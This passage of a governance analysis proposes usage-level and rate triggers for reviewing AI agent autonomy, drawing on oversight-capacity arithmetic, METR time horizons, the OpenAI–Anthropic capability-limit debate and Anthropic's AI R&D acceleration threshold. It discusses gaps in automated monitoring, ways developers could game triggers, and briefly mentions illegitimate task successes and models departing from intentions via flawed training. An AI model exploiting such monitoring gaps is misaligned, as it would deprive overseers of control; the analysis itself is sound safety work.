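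4. The developer should therefore hold a review when the indicator passes the corresponding level.

### Is there a limit to supervision?

The basic claim in step 1 is hard to deny, because a person can read only a limited number of actions in a day, while the number of agents can keep growing. Anthropic found less human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones and offers a similar explanation, that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

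One reply is that supervision doesn't require reading everything. Anthropic argues that people need to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and automated monitors can watch far more activity than people can. But monitors only raise the limit on how much people can supervise, because someone still has to review what the monitors flag and deal with what they miss.

A more serious difficulty is that supervision weakens gradually. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start and did worse as sessions went on, with no obvious point at which supervision failed. A fixed level is therefore a chosen point in a gradual decline, and use below it may still be unsafe.

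### Deriving a level from oversight capacity

One way to estimate the limit is to ask how much an agent could do before anyone noticed a mistake. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions and carries on working. Then:

expected irreversible actions = actions per minute × share of actions that are irreversible × minutes until a person notices

This example uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls appear irreversible, and its other inputs are invented. If an agent takes five actions a minute and a person notices after 45 minutes, it has taken 225 actions, of which 1.8 on average are irreversible. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one irreversible action is 84%. If the person notices after ten minutes, the expected number falls to 0.4 and the chance to 33%. If the agent runs for eight hours overnight, the expected number is about 19.

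The developer can also use the formula to set a maximum detection delay. If the developer accepts an average of one irreversible action before detection, the maximum is 1 ÷ (5 × 0.008), or 25 minutes. The table shows how much this limit changes with the inputs.

| Share of actions that are irreversible | 2 actions a minute | 5 actions a minute | 20 actions a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 250 minutes | 100 minutes | 25 minutes |
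| 0.8% | 63 minutes | 25 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3.2% | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | under 2 minutes |

The 0.8% figure is a rough starting point. Claude classified each call in isolation, so it could not recognise when a series of reversible steps together did something permanent. Some actions may have been simulated, since Anthropic cannot tell, for example, whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through. The sample also over-represents agents that make many small calls, such as repeated edits to files. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. If none of those were irreversible, the share among the rest would be about 1.6%, and the 25-minute limit would fall to 12.5 minutes.

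The figure also doesn't measure severity. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which would count the same as permanently deleting a database. A developer would do better to measure the share of irreversible actions in its own product and count the most harmful ones separately.

A company can also base the level on how many people are available to check actions. Suppose it has ten reviewers who can each examine 60 flagged actions a day, and its automated monitor flags one unattended action in 1,000. The reviewers can keep up with 600,000 unattended actions a day. If an auto-approved session contains 100 actions, that is 6,000 sessions. For a product with 20,000 sessions a day, the company would set its level for the auto-approve share at 30%.

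If the product grows to 40,000 sessions a day, the same 6,000 sessions are only 15% of the total. The company should state the level as a count, or recalculate the percentage as use grows. The result also depends on what the company means by supervision. If reviewers had to see every irreversible action, and 0.8% of actions are irreversible, they could cover only 75,000 unattended actions a day, or 750 sessions. This is under 4% of the original 20,000 sessions.

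Step 2 is therefore only partly true. A developer can calculate a level, but a reasonable change in its standard of supervision can alter the result by a factor of eight. The calculation is easiest for agents used inside the developer's company, where the developer can see how people check the agents' work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well people oversee agents' actions, and includes a snapshot from Anthropic's systems.

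### Does an indicator track the limit?

Turn duration is a poor measure of this exposure. Four subagents that each take five actions a minute reach one expected irreversible action in about six minutes. An agent that waits three hours for an automated test may take almost no actions. A 25-minute trigger on turn duration would miss the first case and fire on the second.

A count of unattended actions would follow exposure more closely, especially if the developer counted irreversible actions separately. The count would need to include scheduled jobs, which the published running-time figures leave out.

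These weaknesses would be a serious problem if crossing the level forced a developer to withdraw its product. A review is much less disruptive, so a rough estimate is enough to justify one. If the level were set too low, though, many reviews would find nothing and staff would learn to ignore the trigger.

### Usage levels and other thresholds

Most thresholds in existing safety frameworks concern what a model can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes three main types. The table summarises them and adds a usage level for comparison.

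| Threshold | What it measures | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing resources used in training | Fairly easy to measure | Can miss dangerous small models and flag harmless large ones |
| Capability | What a model can do | Closer to potential harm than compute | Can miss how people use the model after release |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Most direct link to effects on society | Reliable estimates are not yet available |
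| Usage level | How much unattended work people give agents | Reflects actual deployment | Does not show whether the work is dangerous |

The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which start from an intolerable outcome and depend on whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. It reports that capability thresholds are the most common type in safety frameworks, as a compromise between compute and risk thresholds. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers lack comparable records and understanding of their own systems.

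A usage level could fill the gap that the Forum identifies in capability thresholds. It would serve as an initial filter to identify cases for closer study, similar to the role the Forum gives compute. A level based on expected irreversible actions is somewhat closer to a risk threshold, but it still lacks an estimate of severity.

This broader approach has some expert support. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers from institutions including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of these 379 experts (43.8%) responded, rating their agreement with up to 98 statements on a five-point scale. The researchers also ran a public consultation.

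Participants generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as deciding when a system needs more scrutiny and when it needs more safeguards. They also agreed that some thresholds could be based on the deployment context or a system's level of autonomy, rather than on the model alone. They did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds or how many tiers there should be.

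The survey gives less support to a trigger that a developer sets and checks alone. Participants generally wanted several parties to set thresholds and outsiders to be able to verify them, and they saw conflicts of interest as a major challenge. Most also wanted companies to publicly disclose any threshold they crossed. Usage levels are particularly hard for outsiders to verify because the developer holds the logs.

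Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds were suitable, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Some participants still doubted that they were. The survey also predates most published data on agent use, so it supports the general idea of autonomy thresholds but not any particular number.

### How levels age

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in September 2023. It tested autonomy with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, according to an October 2024 entry in the policy's update history. METR's time horizons show how soon models passed through that range.

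METR added GPT-5 to its results in August 2025, with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.5, added in December, reached nearly five hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, after METR corrected an initial estimate of about 14.5. Models went from the bottom of the range to well beyond the top in about six months.

If a measure doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a given level is its doubling time multiplied by log₂(level ÷ current value). Metavert gives METR's estimate of the doubling time as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that pace, the horizon would reach four times its current value in 258 days, and even ten times in about 14 months.

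METR's results also show that it can be unclear whether a model has passed a level. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A policy that refers to "two-hour tasks" therefore needs to specify which tasks it means and what success rate counts as a crossing.

Anthropic had a related problem with its early policy, which named placeholder tasks. It replaced those tasks with evaluations it considered stronger, and later acknowledged that the policy's wording could have required it to amend the policy as well.

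The measuring instrument can change too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so this revision was mild. However, the instrument is nearing the upper limit of what it can measure. When METR added its most recent model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it included its warning about measurements above 16 hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

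A developer may eventually be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. But it said ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. So it decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When a threshold becomes too hard to measure, a sensible fallback is to extend some of the precautions to all later models.

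Usage levels derived from oversight capacity become outdated for different reasons. Better monitoring or more reviewers can raise the level, while faster agents or higher volumes can lower it. If an agent's speed rises from five actions a minute to 20, the 25-minute limit in the earlier example falls to about six. A developer should record the inputs with the level and recalculate it when any of them changes substantially.

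### The dispute over capability limits

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed whether AI developers should adopt common limits on capability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that on November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could better understand and monitor their models.

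Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. It is another way to express *pretraining loss*, the model's prediction error after the first stage of training. According to Stanciuc, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This resembles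 the argument for deriving usage levels from oversight capacity, although crossing one of OpenAI's limits would require much more than a review.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is too strong, since a limit can need revision for good reasons, as Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour tasks did. But if a developer can raise a limit whenever its product approaches it, the limit constrains nothing. A usage trigger would be more credible if the developer could raise it only after showing, for example, that people now detect mistakes sooner.

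Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The main problem with a fixed limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

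Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, explains that changes to training could worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter.

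Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to focus more on reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports evidence from Anthropic that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is strong evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements and acknowledged the problem of progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues concluded that even a simple perplexity limit would be worthwhile if a reasonable third party administered it. They expected outsiders to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard over time. They mainly worried that companies could accumulate better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly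 once it was lifted.

A usage trigger that requires only a review avoids this last problem, because it does not restrict anything, but it shares the others. A team that wanted to avoid reviews could split long jobs into short turns, or move work into scheduled jobs that the indicator does not cover.

Kaplan's solution was to track capability after all training together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of AI development done by AI and progress in monitoring it deserve at least as much attention as model performance. For usage levels, a sensible minimum would be a duration measure combined with a count of unattended actions.

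### Alert, action and reset levels

A single level leaves little time to prepare. A company that first learns its reviewers are overloaded when the trigger fires may need months to hire more. Two levels can help. At the lower *alert level*, staff check the data, look for a composition effect and estimate when the indicator will reach the higher *action level*. At the action level, the company must hold a full review.

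The gap should depend on how quickly the indicator grows and how long a response takes. In the earlier example, the reviewers could handle 6,000 auto-approved sessions a day. Suppose the daily number of these sessions could double in six months, and the company needs three months to train more reviewers. The number could then grow by a factor of about 1.4 during the training, so the alert level should be about 4,200.

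A trigger can fire repeatedly when an indicator hovers around its action level. If the action level is 6,000 and the daily count averages 5,900 one week, then 6,100, 5,950 and 6,050, the trigger fires twice in four weeks even though little has changed. A separate *reset level* prevents this. After firing, the trigger might become active again only when the count has stayed below 5,000 for four weeks. The waiting period keeps a brief dip, such as during a holiday, from resetting the trigger.

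A reset level has a serious weakness when use keeps growing. If the count never falls back to 5,000, the trigger never becomes active again, even if the count reaches 20,000. The company should therefore end each review by setting the next action level, based on its oversight capacity at that point. If capacity has not increased, the company should not raise the level, and should either add capacity or reduce unattended use.

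## Rates of change as triggers

The alert level in the last example gives the company three months to train reviewers if auto-approved sessions double every six months. If they double every two months, the count rises from the alert level of 4,200 to the action level of 6,000 in about a month, and the new reviewers arrive too late. A rate trigger helps in this case because it fires when an indicator changes faster than a stated pace, whatever the indicator's current value.

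### Change, growth and acceleration

A rate trigger can use absolute change, proportional growth or acceleration. Absolute change is the difference between two readings, such as ten more minutes or five more percentage points. Proportional growth compares the change with the starting value, so a rise from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as a rise from 40 to 80. Acceleration is a change in the pace. A series of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes accelerates in absolute terms, with steps of 10, 20 and 40, but its proportional growth stays at 100% per step.

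Johnston and colleagues found that, among OpenAI's own staff, daily Codex running time rose by the most hours at the top of the distribution but by larger percentages at lower percentiles. Reviewers would therefore look at the heaviest users if a trigger were set in hours, but at lighter users if it were set in percentages.

The standard formulas for proportional growth use the natural logarithm, ln:

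growth rate per day = ln(later reading ÷ earlier reading) ÷ days between the readings

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate, or about 0.693 ÷ growth rate

Growth rates measured as changes in an indicator's logarithm can be added across periods. An indicator that rises by 25% and then falls by 20% is back where it started. Its two logarithmic changes sum to zero, while its percentage changes sum to 5%.

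The longest turns in Anthropic's Claude Code grew from about 25 minutes to about 45 in roughly 100 days. That is a ratio of 1.8, and ln 1.8 is 0.588, so the growth rate was 0.59% a day and the doubling time was 118 days, or about four months.

Acceleration is harder to measure because measuring it requires estimating at least two growth rates, each with its own error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. That comparison used four years of data, and few agent products have existed for that long.

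The result can also depend on the curve the analyst fits. Epoch AI compared seven shapes in its work on acceleration, including a straight line, a line with a single break, and several curves that bend steadily upwards. A line with a break puts the acceleration at one date, while a quadratic curve spreads it over the whole period. A developer that wants an acceleration trigger would have to choose the shape in advance. Anthropic has a related threshold for doubled progress in AI, and according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

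### Fixing the window

The four-month doubling time depends on when the measurement stops. The 99.9th percentile fell after early January, to about 42 minutes by mid-February. The table applies the same formula to four windows. Anthropic gives no figure for mid-November, so 33.5 minutes is an estimate that assumes steady growth up to January.

| Window | Length | Readings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
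| Late September to early January | 100 days | 25 to 45 minutes | 118 days |
| Late September to mid-February | 140 days | 25 to 42 minutes | 187 days |
| Mid-November to mid-February | 90 days | 33.5 to 42 minutes | 276 days |
| Early January to mid-February | 40 days | 45 to 42 minutes | None, because the indicator fell |

A trigger for doubling times under six months would fire on the first window and on none of the others. A developer that could choose the window after seeing the data could therefore choose whether to hold a review. This can happen without bad faith. Anthropic's summary and the account in The Decoder, a technology news site, both lead with the near doubling, which ends at the peak, and mention the later decline further down.

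A longer window is less sensitive to measurement errors, but a sudden rise takes longer to show up in it. Suppose each reading can be 10% too high or too low. An indicator that hasn't changed can then appear to grow by 22%. Over 30 days, this looks like doubling every 104 days, which is faster than the real growth in Anthropic's series. Over 90 days, it looks like doubling every 311 days. Fitting a line through the logarithms of all the weekly readings helps because the result then depends less on the first and last readings.

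Holidays are a further problem, because a 90-day window that ends in early January would include any hobby projects from the winter break. Comparing each period with the same period a year earlier removes the seasonal effect, but this requires a year of data on the product first, and by then its longest turns may have doubled in length three times.

Product changes can also fall inside the window. Anthropic's switch to auto mode in August 2026 would probably have set off a rate trigger on the auto-approve share, although the company had announced the change a week earlier. A developer would learn more from reviewing planned changes before launch. After the launch, it could start a new window at the new level so that the jump does not hide later gradual drift.

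### Why shares need a different scale

Turn duration can keep doubling for a long time, but a share must stay between 0% and 100%, so both absolute and proportional changes in a share are misleading near either limit.

Rounded to whole numbers, the share of Codex users who sent at least one eight-hour task rose from 2% to 26% in five months, a gain of 24 percentage points and a thirteenfold increase. If an auto-approve share rose from 90% to 99%, it would gain only nine points and grow by only 10%, so a trigger set at a ten-point gain or 20% growth would not fire. Yet the share of sessions in which people approve actions would fall from 10% to 1%, or from 100,000 sessions to 10,000 in a product with a million sessions a month.

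The *log-odds* scale handles both ends of the range. The odds are the share divided by the remainder, so a share of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(share ÷ (1 − share))

The log-odds for the Codex users rise by 2.85, from ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98), or −3.89, to ln(0.26 ÷ 0.74), or −1.05. The log-odds for the auto-approve share rise by 2.40, from ln 9, or 2.20, to ln 99, or 4.60. The two changes are similar in size, and both are much larger than a ten-point rise in the middle of the scale.

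| Change in share | Percentage points | Growth of the share | Change in the remainder | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 26% | 24 | 13 times | 98% to 74% | 2.85 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 1.2 times | 55% to 45% | 0.40 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 1.1 times | 10% to 1% | 2.40 |

A trigger on this scale could fire when the log-odds rise by more than 1 in a quarter. The share would have to pass 23% if it started at 10%, 73% if it started at 50%, and 96% if it started at 90%.

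Log-odds also suit new habits, which often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt them. If the spread follows the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the log-odds rise at a constant rate. For example, Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had a rule that skips some permission prompts, and that this share was growing by roughly five points every five weeks. If it kept gaining five points every five weeks, the share would pass 100% in about a year, which is impossible. If the log-odds rose at the equivalent constant rate instead, the share would be about 88% after 50 weeks.

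The log-odds scale has drawbacks. It treats a rise from 1% to 10% like a rise from 90% to 99%, although people still supervise nine sessions in ten after the first. It is undefined at 0% and 100%, and near those ends small classification errors become large. If an automated classifier wrongly detects a human in 2% of unattended sessions, it can never report an unattended share above 98%, so the log-odds stop at 3.9 however far supervision falls. A large change in log-odds also doesn't mean an equally large change in exposure. When the auto-approve share goes from 90% to 99%, the number of unattended sessions grows by only a tenth, but the number of sessions in which a person might notice and report a problem falls steeply.

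### What speed can reveal

One of the two main advantages of rate triggers over fixed levels is earlier warning. If turn duration is 25 minutes and doubles every 118 days, a fixed trigger at 100 minutes would not fire for almost eight months. A rate trigger with a 90-day window could fire after three months, leaving almost five for a review and any new safeguards.

Fast growth can also show that safeguards are falling behind, even when the level still looks modest, because monitoring software and trained reviewers take time to add. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published about its own agents, describes automated monitors that flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. If agent activity and flags doubled while people still read 50, they would see one flagged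 transcript in 4,000 instead of one in 2,000. The most serious cases might still reach them, but only if the monitors ranked the cases correctly.

This suggests that the rate at which a company can expand oversight can justify the pace in a rate trigger, much as oversight capacity can justify a level. For example, a company might have twice the review capacity it needs and be able to expand that capacity by 20% a quarter. If unattended work doubles every four months, it grows by 68% a quarter and uses up the spare capacity in about six months. Growth of up to 20% a quarter would never use it up. A trigger at 20% a quarter therefore marks the pace above which the safeguards start to fall behind, and the company can defend the number with its own hiring and engineering records.

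### Low bases, slow drift and plateaus

One objection to rate triggers is that successful new products nearly always grow fast. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 65 days or less. Inside OpenAI, the median worker's monthly output across Codex and ChatGPT grew at least tenfold in every job function between November 2025 and June 2026. A trigger for doubling within four months would have fired for the number of Codex users and for output in every job function. Johnston and colleagues also found large proportional growth in non-technical jobs outside the company, yet the average legal user still produced only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex.

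Some rapid growth from a low base may also result from where a classification sets its threshold. IT之家 reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. Claude itself rates each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. If many tasks are just below the threshold for "leads", a modest improvement can move them all above it at about the same time. A reviewer would want to see how tasks moved across the whole scale before concluding that Claude's role had changed so abruptly.

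A *minimum level*, below which the trigger is inactive, removes most alarms of this kind, but it also shortens the notice. If the share of Codex users with eight-hour tasks rose at a constant pace in log-odds, it passed 10% about three months into the five-month rise. A minimum of 10% would have kept the trigger inactive until then. Like a fixed level, the minimum is safer as a count than as a percentage. It should also apply to all of the developer's products combined, or the developer could keep launching new products that each start below it.

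A more serious weakness is that the trigger misses slow drift, because a steady pace just under the limit never sets it off. The permission rules in Claude Code, for example, spread by five points every five weeks, or about 4.3 points a month, so a trigger at five points a month would not have fired while they went from half of users to most of them. A *cap on cumulative change* fixes this by requiring a review once the indicator has moved by a stated amount since the last review, however long that took. A cap of 15 points would have prompted a review after about 15 weeks. Statistical methods such as CUSUM, which add up small deviations over time, do this more systematically.

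A cap on cumulative change is a fixed-level trigger whose level moves after each review. It can therefore still produce shifting baselines if reviewers approve another 15 points each time and measure the next 15 from there. Each review should also report the total change since the first baseline.

The third weakness is that rate triggers don't fire once growth stops. An auto-approve share that has stayed at 95% for a year has a growth rate of zero, even though people supervise almost nothing. Codex already produces 99.8% of the output tokens of OpenAI's staff, so that share has almost no room to grow. Meanwhile, the running time of the heaviest users among them grew at a pace that would double it in about 71 days. A rate trigger on running time would have caught this growth, but one on token share would have missed it. Tracking several indicators helps, but if they have all levelled off,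 only a trigger set at a fixed level or a regular scheduled review will catch the problem.

### The same level at two speeds

One product reaches 10,000 unattended sessions a day in a month, while another takes two years. Once at that level, both create the same daily exposure, which raises the question of what faster growth adds to the risk.

The slower product is worse on total harm. If both products grew linearly, the fast one has run 150,000 unattended sessions so far and the slow one about 3.65 million. At one serious failure per 100,000 sessions, the fast product would average 1.5 failures and the slow one about 36.

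Developers also learn what can go wrong from those failures. If the failures occur independently, the fast product has about a 22% chance of reaching its full level without any. Its developer may then conclude that the product is safe, even though it has had little time to fail.

The clearest disadvantage of speed appears after the first failure. Suppose each developer discovers the fault after its product has run 100,000 sessions, and needs 90 days to fix it. The slow product is then running about 1,700 sessions a day and has two more failures on average before the repair is complete. The fast product is close to its full level by then and has nine more failures on average.

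OpenAI's staff offer a rough real-world comparison. After months of gradual growth, Codex accounted for more than half of engineers' AI use by January 2026. The legal and recruiting teams went from about 20% to 75% within a month, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. These teams may have benefited from company training and from what the engineers had learned, so the speed of the change doesn't prove they were careless. But lessons from programming may not fully apply to their work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, while in some other fields checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A mistake in a contract could go unnoticed for much longer than a mistake in code.

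How much speed matters therefore depends on how long people take to find and fix a fault. If the two developers in the invented example could fix it in a week instead of 90 days, the slow product would average about 0.1 further failures and the fast one about 0.6. A developer whose customers discover mistakes months later needs a stricter rate trigger than one that can find and fix faults quickly.

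## Progress-rate thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks each include a rate trigger, but these triggers cover how fast AI improves, not how people use the companies' products. Anthropic's is still the closest real example of a rate trigger on an autonomy indicator. It has a baseline, a stated pace and consequences, and in 2026 both Anthropic and an outside evaluator applied it to Anthropic's data.

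### The conditions in Anthropic's threshold

The threshold is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still treated that version as the latest on November 6. The policy singles out AI research because faster progress there could bring all the other dangers the policy lists much sooner.

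Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which is the rate trigger. It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen in the absence of significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
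2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The first condition combines two kinds of baseline, a past record and a forecast. The three invented cases below show how they interact, assuming the expected rate means the rate without AI's help. Rates are in points a year on a capability index.

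| Case | Fastest past rate | Expected rate without AI | Actual rate | Double both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady trend | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| More computing power would have sped things up anyway | 10 | 14 | 22 | No, only the past rate |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 11 | No, only the expected rate |

The policy's changelog says Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in the third case, where progress is constant or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown, there is less reason to expect a runaway trend.

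The exemption makes sense for a threshold on progress, but a usage trigger shouldn't copy it. Suppose half of a product's customers leave and the rest run twice as many unattended sessions. The total stays the same, but the remaining customers have changed how they work, and a reviewer would want to know why.

### How doubling turns 9-fold into 81-fold

A footnote in the policy defines double the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a developer's computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, which is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power alone (a 9-fold "effective scaleup"). Double the rate therefore means an 81-fold effective scaleup in one year (9 × 9), not 18-fold (2 × 9).

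In the same example, if computing power still only triples, researchers would need to make three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year to achieve the doubling. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which equals three years of tripling (3 × 3 × 3).

Anthropic clarified this part of the policy within weeks of publishing version 3.0 in February 2026. The original wording referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which Anthropic acknowledged could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, published in April, specified the rate of progress.

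Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, explains why the two meanings differ so much. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up discovery by the same amount. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra allows for an increase in pace within that range, then raises the labour estimate to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and self-reports of productivity are weak support for it.

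Under the same model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. In the policy's example, where algorithms supply half of all progress, total progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. If the threshold refers to productivity, it would be crossed then, long before progress itself doubled.

A usage trigger could have the same ambiguity. If a developer promises a review when delegated work "doubles", it should say whether it means the number of tasks, the hours of human work in those tasks, or the rate at which those hours grow.

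By version 3.4, the threshold no longer included the dates 2018 to 2024. The baseline is now any extended period without significant AI contributions. This avoids tying the baseline to years that are no longer very relevant, but the policy gives no test for deciding when AI's contribution became significant.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic first reported on automated research under the new policy in February 2026, when it judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's argument but accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked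 substantial acceleration before full automation.

By spring, Anthropic was calculating AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. When it measured Claude Mythos Preview in April, it compared the slope of the index before and after a chosen break. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The same model scores therefore put the speedup either below the policy's threshold or far above it, depending on the break. The 4.28 figure is less reliable because the slope after Opus 4.6 is based on a very short period.

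Anthropic made its next formal judgment in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on August 14, and it covered the period to July 15. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

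METR had access to a private version of the report, which was more equivocal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

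METR seems right about this. Anthropic had a reason to answer "no", since it believed its estimate erred on the high side. But no one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to separate 1.97 from 2, and a public reader had no way to know that the answer was so close. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the warning threshold had been crossed, but they agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low.

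Anthropic revised the threshold on July 8, one week before the date on which it assessed itself against that threshold. The revision probably didn't decide the outcome, because the changelog describes a case in which progress is constant or slowing, which was not Anthropic's situation. Even so, a developer that rewrites a trigger when a reading is close to it should publish the result under both the old and new wording.

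### What METR found in the autumn

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, the same day as its review of the August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

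METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. These are its main figures:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
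| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth and weaken the case for a doubling. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would leave that case mostly intact.

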